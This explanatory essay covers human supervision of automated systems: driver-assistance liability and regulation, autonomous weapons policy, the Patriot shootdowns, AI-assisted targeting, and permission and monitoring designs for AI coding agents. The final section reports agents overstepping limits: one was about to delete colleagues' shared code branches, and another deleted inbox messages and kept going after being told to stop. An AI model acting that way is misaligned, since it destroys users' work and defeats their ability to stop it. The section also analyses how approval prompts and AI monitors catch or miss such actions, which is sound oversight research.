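Tesla argues that it told drivers to stay attentive, that McGee knew he was supposed to watch the road, and that he chose to look for his phone. Its lawyers said the verdict "defies common sense" and that carmakers can't be held responsible for reckless drivers, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. People can misuse any car, and they don't normally sue the maker of an ordinary one because its driver reached for a phone. The Chamber of Commerce adds that the verdict would create a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. A carmaker could then follow normal practice, warn its customers clearly and still lose in court.

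The plaintiffs argued that Tesla undermined its own warning. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. The judge allowed the jury to hear about Elon Musk's public claims for the system, over Tesla's objection. If a driver reads in the manual that the car needs watching but hears from the chief executive that it nearly drives itself, the chief executive's claim is more pleasant to believe.

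A more general objection to relying on warnings is that knowing about a danger is not always enough to avoid it. A warning works well for a hot surface, but drivers of a Level 2 car have to keep watching for hours while almost nothing goes wrong, and attention declines in these conditions even in trained operators like Uber's.

McGee's case is not the best illustration of this, because he bent down deliberately instead of drifting off. But his sense of the danger would have depended on what he thought the car could do, so Tesla's marketing is relevant. On these facts, it is reasonable to hold the driver mainly responsible and the maker partly responsible. It is much less clear whether Tesla's conduct deserved $200 million in punishment.

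### European rules for supervised driving

In Europe, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the conditions for approving Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The driver remains responsible throughout, but the car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver doesn't respond to its warnings, the car must bring itself to a safe stop.

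The regulation's introduction gives much the same reason as the research on vigilance, that drivers trust a better system more and supervise it less. The regulation also acknowledges that no authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the manufacturer's instructions. It prohibits a Level 2 system from switching off the car's automatic emergency braking while the system is driving, as Uber chose to do in Tempe.

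According to the regulation, current driver-monitoring systems can detect physical signs of disengagement but can't directly detect whether a driver with open eyes is thinking about something else. They also take time to respond. If a monitor waited five seconds before its first warning (an invented figure), a car at McGee's speed of about 91 feet a second would travel about 455 feet before the warning came. Monitoring helps mainly by discouraging long or repeated lapses, and it can easily miss a short one that happens when the driver needs to act.

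Regulation 171 distinguishes three ways for a manoeuvre such as a lane change to begin:

- The driver commands it.
- The system proposes it, and carries it out only if the driver confirms.
- The system starts it by itself after giving the driver enough notice to react.

A car is advisory for a manoeuvre if the driver has to confirm it, whereas the driver is supervising if the car only gives notice. Regulators have been moving from the first arrangement, level 5 on Sheridan's scale, to the second, level 6. The original text of UN R171 left blank the requirements for manoeuvres that the system starts. A first set of amendments, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), provided for these manoeuvres and let some systems skip requests to put hands on the wheel.

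In 2026 a UN working group backed a second set of changes, which improves driver monitoring but extends hands-off driving further. Norway welcomed the better monitoring but objected that the changes may bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The objection is reasonable, because each extension gives the driver less to do while the legal duty to watch stays the same.

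Tesla's newer system, sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is the main test of these rules. The Netherlands gave it preliminary approval in April 2026, and nearly a dozen countries followed (Faisal, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, 2026). Italy approved it in November (Chen, *Tesla's assisted driving system gets the green light for rollout in Italy*, 2026). EU member states may vote on 15 December on whether to approve it for the whole bloc, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group. ETSC had already complained in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee could meet in private and allow hands-off driving in cities on the basis of a single national approval.

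Tesla has made concessions on the system's name and speed. It now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, after Germany's transport minister called the old name "misleading" (Salisbury's *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, 2026). Regulation 171 already discourages makers from using terms that national authorities consider misleading. Tesla also asked to reduce how far the system may exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10%, and the Dutch authority approved the request (Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026).

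Whether the monitoring works is less certain. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked the road safety regulator about the monitoring after videos showed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel. The videos can't show how common this is among Tesla drivers. The safety file behind the European approval might help answer the question, but Tesla asked for it to stay sealed.

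### Immunity for the UK's "user in charge"

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A Level 2 car therefore can't qualify, however well it drives, and McGee would have been an ordinary driver under the Act.

If the government authorises a car to drive itself, the person in the driving seat becomes the *user in charge* while the feature is on. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), provides that this person commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven. The immunity doesn't cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user in charge can still be guilty of an offence. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls or a car the user leaves parked illegally.

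The car may issue a *transition demand*, which tells the user to take control by the end of a set period. The Act doesn't fix the length of this period, but it must be long enough for the user to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally until the period ends.

| What happens after the demand | Is the user criminally liable for the driving? |
|---|---|
| At 10 seconds the car, still driving itself, runs a red light | No |
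| At 15 seconds the user takes over and hits a car that the software had followed too closely | No, if the user drove as a careful and competent driver would |
| At 40 seconds nobody has taken over, and the car stops on a motorway as its approved design provides | Yes, if stopping there is an offence |
| At 40 seconds nobody has taken over, and the car swerves into another lane when it should have stopped safely | No |

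The last row matters most for a user who falls asleep. The user has a duty to respond, but the Act also requires authorised cars to deal safely with a user who doesn't. If the car fails to do this and that failure causes the offence, the user keeps the immunity.

Users have to prove that they were in charge and that the transition period had not ended. Like Uber's drivers in Amsterdam, they will depend on records that a company holds. The Act lets the government require companies to collect such data and share it with public authorities and insurers.

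Each authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally. The company must be of good repute and financially sound. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car commits a traffic infraction. This is probably better suited to software faults than convicting the company of the driving offence in the user's place, since a suspension can take every car with the fault out of self-driving use.

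The immunity covers only criminal law. Under a 2018 act, the insurer compensates people injured while an insured car is driving itself and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A victim in Angulo's position would therefore not have to prove a defect in a claim against the manufacturer before being compensated.

Nobody can yet rely on the immunity. Part 1 of the Act, which creates the authorisation scheme, was not in force in June 2026. The government can't authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles, and a consultation on the draft ran until 9 September, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Rules on permits for automated taxis and buses have applied since 15 May 2026, and the government has opened a pilot scheme for these services.

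From 7 January 2027, companies may not use terms such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "drive itself" to market cars to UK users unless the cars are officially approved as able to drive themselves. The name Full Self-Driving would presumably break this rule, even with "Supervised" in brackets after it. "Autopilot" is not on the list of restricted terms, but the Act separately makes it an offence to mislead users into thinking that an unapproved car can safely drive itself.

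### Waymo's remote staff

Waymo runs Level 4 taxis with nobody in the driving seat, but people still help the cars remotely. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains SAE's distinction between two kinds of remote work. In *remote driving*, a person outside the car takes over the whole driving task. In *remote assistance*, a person tells the car where to go when it can't decide, but the car still does the driving. Waymo's staff mainly provide assistance. For example, a car facing a blocked street might send them images so they can tell it which way is clear.

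If the car waits for the answer, the human is in the loop for that one decision. Unlike in Vasquez's job, nobody has to watch the rest of the trip. If 1,000 cars each sent one question an hour and each answer took two minutes, about 33 people would be busy at any time on average, whereas continuous supervision would take 1,000. A power cut that knocked out a city's traffic lights could make hundreds of cars send questions at once, so an operator would need spare staff or cars that can wait safely.

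Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting that it needs help, and a car that mistakes a closed road for an open one may never send a request. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, Fortune reported that month. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The UK Act would make the licensed operator of a driverless service responsible for detecting problems as well as responding to them, so only answering the cars' requests would probably not meet that duty.

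Waymo's overall safety record is nevertheless strong. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, also reported by Fortune, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The difference is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the cars are equally safe in every setting, such as a freeway closure. It is also hard to conclude much about deaths from this mileage, because human drivers would be expected to have only about three fatal crashes over that distance, given the US rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles.

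### Does liability make cars safer?

Making the manufacturer pay should improve safety where the manufacturer can prevent crashes cheaply. Suppose that better driver monitoring would cost a carmaker $50 million across its fleet and prevent crashes that do $100 million of harm. If courts always assign the carmaker 33% of the damages, the monitoring saves it only $33 million, so the carmaker has no financial reason to install it. If the carmaker must pay all the damages, the monitoring saves it $100 million and is worth installing. Punitive damages can have a similar effect, though the amount a jury will choose is hard to predict.

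Opponents reply that large awards delay useful technology. The three attorneys general made this argument in the Benavides appeal, according to ifeng Tech's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese summary of their brief. Liability can have this effect. Suppose a new system prevents 100 serious crashes and causes 40 others. There are 60 fewer serious crashes, but the maker pays for the 40 and receives nothing from the people who were never hurt. It will release the system only if customers pay enough for the extra safety, perhaps because their insurance becomes cheaper. Otherwise it may wait until the system causes far fewer crashes, and in the meantime people will die in crashes the system would have prevented.

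This argument is stronger for driverless cars than for Autopilot. If closer monitoring or a more honest name would have made McGee watch the road, preventing his crash did not require withholding Autopilot. Regulators can also demand such changes directly. Tesla adopted a new name and a lower speed margin in Europe while it was seeking approval there, and these changes are easier to connect to the regulators' demands than to the Miami verdict.

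At Level 2, moving all liability to the maker would also remove one reason for drivers to watch the road, although they would still risk prosecution and their own lives. At Level 3 and above, the feature is meant to let them stop watching. The FIA, the international motoring federation, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. It was responding to UN rules, approved in June 2026, that set common safety requirements for fully automated driving (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

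If the driver bears all the liability at Level 2 and the maker bears it from Level 3, a maker with very good software can save money by keeping the driver nominally in charge, which makes the driver a moral crumple zone. Verdicts like Benavides weaken this incentive by making Level 2 expensive for makers too. They might therefore encourage a company to finish developing a car that needs no supervision, or to monitor its drivers properly until it has one. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems would have had the opposite effect, but it stalled in committee in March 2026.

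## Operator approval and supervision of weapons

Carmakers can largely choose whether their customers supervise a car or just ride in it, but in the US military a written policy governs the equivalent choice for weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the targets, and requires senior officials to approve many of the weapons that select their own. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and its definition of an autonomous weapon has been widely used in the international debate, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

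### Three kinds of weapon in Directive 3000.09

A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

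| Weapon | If the operator does nothing after activation | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | It attacks only targets the operator has already selected | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | It attacks targets it has selected | Required, except for some defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | It attacks targets it has selected, and the operator may be unable to stop it | Required, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

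A semi-autonomous weapon is an advisory system with respect to the choice of target, and an operator-supervised weapon is a supervised system. People control other autonomous weapons mainly in advance, by limiting where and for how long they may attack.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, provided that the operator selects the target. The operator may also select a specific group of targets. For example, a missile is semi-autonomous if it homes in on a formation of ten tanks that the operator picked out. The same missile is autonomous if the operator sends it to search a valley for any tank of a certain model, because the operator has then chosen only a type of target.

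Pentagon officials sometimes misdescribe the policy. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who used to direct the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, had already pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the directive contains no such requirement. A person has to activate an autonomous weapon but does not have to approve each target it then attacks, so the official's statement is true only if activating the weapon counts as being in the loop.

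### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. They check, among other things, that the weapon will attack only within the time and area its commanders intend, and that it will break off or ask the operator if it cannot. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. Utah's prescribing pilots seem to have a less strict rule about updates.

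Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts three groups from senior review:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles, ships or aircraft with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, if the targets are equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

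The directive does not explain these exemptions, but the first is easy to justify. Suppose a crew has 60 seconds to respond to incoming missiles and needs 10 seconds to check each one. The crew has time to approve a shot at a single missile, but if 12 arrive together, it can approve shots at only six, and the other six may kill the people it is protecting. A supervised weapon can fire at all 12 while the crew looks for mistakes. Limiting the exemption to equipment also makes it less likely that a mistake will kill someone.

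The Pentagon added the second exemption in 2023. It is harder to justify than the first because the vehicle under attack has nobody on board to protect. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst, told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The dog would still need senior review before it could fire at people on its own.

Exempt weapons must undergo testing and legal review like any others, and their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper, the US government called it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. This flexibility suits a policy that covers both missile defence and drones, but it also makes a breach hard to prove.

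Outsiders can't easily check how the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. Congress has since partly addressed these concerns by requiring the Pentagon to notify it of waivers, according to AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

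### The 2026 order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The 2023 version was still current in July, when Tan argued for updating its definitions instead of replacing them (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026).

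The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A supervised weapon can meet this definition, and a weapon that people correct only after an attack might also meet it. A revised directive could therefore comply with the memorandum without requiring anyone to approve targets.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene or end an attack, and that the military record how the weapons selected targets. It would also ban using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate's supervision requirement would go further than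 the current directive, which lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons that operators can't stop. But a right to intervene protects people only if operators can recognise a mistake in time, which the Patriot missile crews of 2003 mostly couldn't do.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors. It can require an operator's approval for each shot or fire automatically unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed all three people on board.

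The first was a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot software classified it as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed the two airmen.

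The inquiry found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The crew's training had focused much more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't easily consult their headquarters or see its wider picture of the airspace. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed, but waiting would have seemed reckless to them because they believed a missile was about to hit them.

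On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system reported a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the original Directive 3000.09, writes that the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, without an order to fire. If the system had needed approval for each shot, readying the launchers would have been a harmless precaution.

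The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, that batteries had too little information about what else was in the air, and that Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to support it. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, also concluded that crews had trusted the automation uncritically. The army's training had therefore contributed to the crews' automation bias.

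The crews' trust was especially dangerous because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software had recognised every missile and, to use an invented error rate, mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000. It would have given about four false missile warnings along with nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been about friendly aircraft. An operator who knew this would have good reason to hesitate, but one trained to expect massed missile attacks would see no reason to.

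Requiring approval would probably have helped White more than the Tornado's crew. The operators who shot down the Tornado had themselves decided to fire, but they had little to go on except the software's classification. A working link to headquarters or narrower criteria would have helped them more than another approval step. But in a real missile barrage, waiting for approval could cause more deaths than it prevents. The Board's recommendation therefore makes most sense for a campaign like that of 2003, with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

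Today, a Patriot battery defending a staffed base against missiles would fit the directive's first exemption. The exemption covers only equipment targets, but that limit does not protect the people aboard an aircraft that the software misclassifies as a missile. Both crews in 2003 thought they were dealing with missiles.

### AI systems that recommend targets

Some military software analyses intelligence and suggests whom or what to attack, but an officer orders the strike. The directive does not apply to this software because it is not a weapon. If a person then chooses the target and a guided bomb hits it, the bomb is a semi-autonomous weapon at most and needs no senior review, even if the person relied heavily on the software.

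The best-known allegations about such software concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli–Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described an AI system called Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it labeled up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

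One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and had added nothing except a stamp of approval. The officers said the check often consisted of confirming that the target was a man. The investigation reported that the army had approved this use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred people and finding the system about 90% accurate.

The Israeli military denied the main allegations. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and military orders.

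Both sides therefore agree that a database helps analysts find targets. They disagree about whether it marked people as militants and how carefully officers checked its results. The officers' accounts are detailed and support one another, but outsiders can't compare them with the military's records, and six people may not represent practice across the force.

If the reported figures are right, the review could have caught few of the system's errors. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people would take about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks' work for a single officer. A 10% error rate would mean that the system wrongly marked 3,700 of them. Checking a target's sex would catch only the women among those 3,700, so *c* in the error model would be close to zero for men. These calculations don't show how many people the military attacked because of a wrong rating, since it did not necessarily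 attack everyone on the list.

Even on the officers' account, Lavender was an advisory system because no strike took place until someone authorised it. A rule requiring only human approval would have permitted its use. The general law of war also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whatever tool they used to identify it. A 20-second check would be hard to justify under that requirement if the officer had time for a longer one.

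*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would let weapons reviewers test its accuracy before anyone uses it. It is hard to decide which software to include, since officers also use maps, search tools and ordinary databases to choose targets. One possible limit, based on the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, is to include a tool only if officers draw strongly on its output when they choose targets.

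### Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may act in ways neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. In that case, he argued, nobody is responsible in the usual sense.

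Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He claimed that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered an autonomous weapon that deliberately attacks soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could make such choices. Its commander did not order the attack and could not have predicted it, and the machine can't be meaningfully punished. Since it would be unfair to blame any of them, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

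Sparrow's argument is about machines that make their own choices in a fairly strong sense. It applies less well to Patriot, because people wrote its classification rules and could have made them narrower. Modern systems trained on data fall in between, because nobody writes their rules one by one, but engineers can measure how often they fail.

Militaries usually reply that commanders remain responsible. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, and "not within the software itself". Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, likewise read the June memorandum as placing accountability within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. However, the sentence in the memorandum that holds commanders accountable refers to obligations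 about free speech, surveillance and privacy, so it offers little guidance on who is accountable for a mistaken attack.

A comparison with artillery supports the reply. An officer who fires artillery doesn't know exactly where each shell will land but is still responsible for firing it near a village. In the same way, a commander who knows that a weapon misidentifies one target in 50 can be responsible for using it where civilians are present. The comparison holds as long as the commander has a realistic idea of the risk. If the weapon was tested in the desert and then used in a city, the known error rate may be a poor guide to the risk there, and the blame may belong mainly to whoever approved it for the city.

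A commander who took every reasonable precaution may also have done nothing wrong, in which case nobody is to blame for the deaths. Sparrow would consider this unacceptable, but it can happen with ordinary weapons too, for example when a well-maintained missile malfunctions, so such cases alone don't rule out autonomous weapons. Blaming commanders unfairly seems at least as serious a danger. They become a moral crumple zone if a policy holds them responsible without giving them the information or time to control the weapon.

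### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often call for *meaningful human control* over weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
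- *Tracing*: its actions can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or operating it who understands what it can do and that they are morally responsible for its effects.

In the Tornado case, the crew wanted to shoot down only things that threatened them. The Patriot software responded to speed and course, which were a poor guide to whether the Tornado was a threat, so the tracking condition was not met. It is less clear whether the tracing condition was met. The crew knew that they would be responsible for firing, but their training had not prepared them for false alarms. The people who set the broad criteria or sent the battery out without its communications equipment may have been better able to foresee the risk.

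Unlike the causal test, neither condition requires a person to approve an attack. A well-tested defensive weapon with competent supervisors could meet both, while a weapon whose targets an officer approves in 20 seconds might meet neither. But the conditions are hard to turn into rules. An inspector can check whether a weapon has a stop button much more easily than whether it responds to the right moral reasons, and officers, lawyers and civilians may disagree about which reasons those are.

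### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draw up elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group was due to report to a conference of the treaty's members in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by the end of that year, but there is still no treaty in force specifically on autonomous weapons.

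The experts work by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in December 2024 it backed further talks by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. But its resolutions don't bind states, and a treaty negotiated without the main military powers wouldn't bind those powers. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, such as its 2023 political declaration on military AI.

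Much of the Geneva discussion has centred on a two-part approach, which would ban weapons that can't be used in line with the law of war and regulate the rest. A draft from 2025 describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. That wording would cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, but probably not a system like the one the Israeli officers described, because an officer still ordered each strike.

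## Approving and monitoring the actions of AI agents

A weapon's operator usually decides on one attack at a time. An *AI agent* carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, so the person overseeing it may face hundreds of small decisions in an afternoon.

Imagine that a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to repair the checkout page and then clean up old branches, which are separate versions of the code. The agent reads files, edits some of them, installs a software package and runs tests. Near the end, it prepares to delete branches on the company's shared server, where colleagues keep unfinished work, but the developer meant only the branches on her own computer. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a similar real incident in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

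### Four ways to control an agent

| Permission design | What the developer sees | If the developer is away |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Every request, often as a single command | The agent waits at the first request |
| Approval of risky actions only | The few requests that a rule or another AI has flagged | The agent works until it reaches a flagged action, then waits |
| Live monitoring with a stop button | A running list of what the agent is doing | The agent finishes the task, including the deletion |
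| Limits set in advance | The limits beforehand and the result afterwards | The agent finishes whatever the limits allow |

An AI agent is advisory at each step if a developer must approve every action, and it is a supervised system if the developer can only stop it. If the developer approves only risky actions, the agent is advisory for those and acts on its own for the rest. The developer can also set limits in advance, which can work while the developer is asleep, but only if software outside the agent enforces them.

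An instruction restrains an AI agent only as long as the agent follows it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. An account without permission to delete anything would have protected her messages even though the agent didn't follow her instructions. For the same reason, a stop button should shut the agent down rather than send it a message asking it to stop.

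Designs that rely on approval also depend on what the request shows the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of such designs, finds that most approval requests in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Some products ask the user to approve a plan instead, which makes the purpose clearer but hides the individual commands.

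*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that even a clear description of an action may not be enough to judge it, because other necessary information can lie elsewhere. An agent might copy a customer list into a folder and, forty steps later, make that folder public to share a test result. Each request could look harmless to someone who had forgotten the other.

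### One harmful request among 200

If the checkout task produces 200 requests and the developer spends 10 seconds on each, she spends about 33 minutes on approvals. Only the deletion is harmful, so a developer who approved every request without looking would be right 99.5% of the time. After 150 harmless requests, she has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

Anthropic tested this situation with 1,053 paid testers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the developer's deletion were equally likely to be any of the 200 requests, those rates would give her about an 8% chance of stopping it.

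An automated check, in which another AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where none of their own code was at risk, so they were probably less careful than developers usually would be. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. But 13.6% is so low that users could catch three times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

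People did much better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these unrequested actions. They saw only 18 requests, in plain language, and more than a third should have been refused. Any of these differences could explain the better result, and the last fits the finding that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often.

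An automated check can also block harmless actions. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the company's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. At these rates, it would stop the developer's deletion 89% of the time and block about 0.8 of her 199 harmless actions on average. It would prevent only slightly more errors than it causes, so its value comes mainly from preventing a more serious one. A wrongly blocked action usually just makes the agent try another way, while the deletion could set a colleague back by weeks.

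### How people respond to approval requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Like a low override rate in hiring, this doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most requests are presumably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which is more revealing. Some may simply prefer a different approach, but users are willing to disagree when they have something substantial to read.

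Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how developers described their own behaviour in 18 interviews and a survey. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. The respondents were volunteers describing themselves, so the true share of careful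 readers is probably lower.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review had contributed to the harm in 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the approval request had been uninformative, and some involved both. People report accidents much more often than uneventful sessions, so the figures don't show how common such losses are.

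In Yan's experiment, setting rules in advance made the problem worse. One group of 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent made a request. When the requests came, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action individually. For the lounge pass, the figures were 61% and 32%.

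Part of this gap arises because participants who chose "never" did not see those requests, so the more permissive participants answered them. This can't explain the whole gap, because the group with rules also blocked fewer unrequested actions overall, about 40% compared with 60%. Perhaps they already felt protected by the rules, but the experiment did not test this. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The "never" rules blocked 31 of the unrequested actions without anyone having to pay attention, whereas an "ask" rule only postpones a decision.

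### Why experienced users interrupt more

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping), and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

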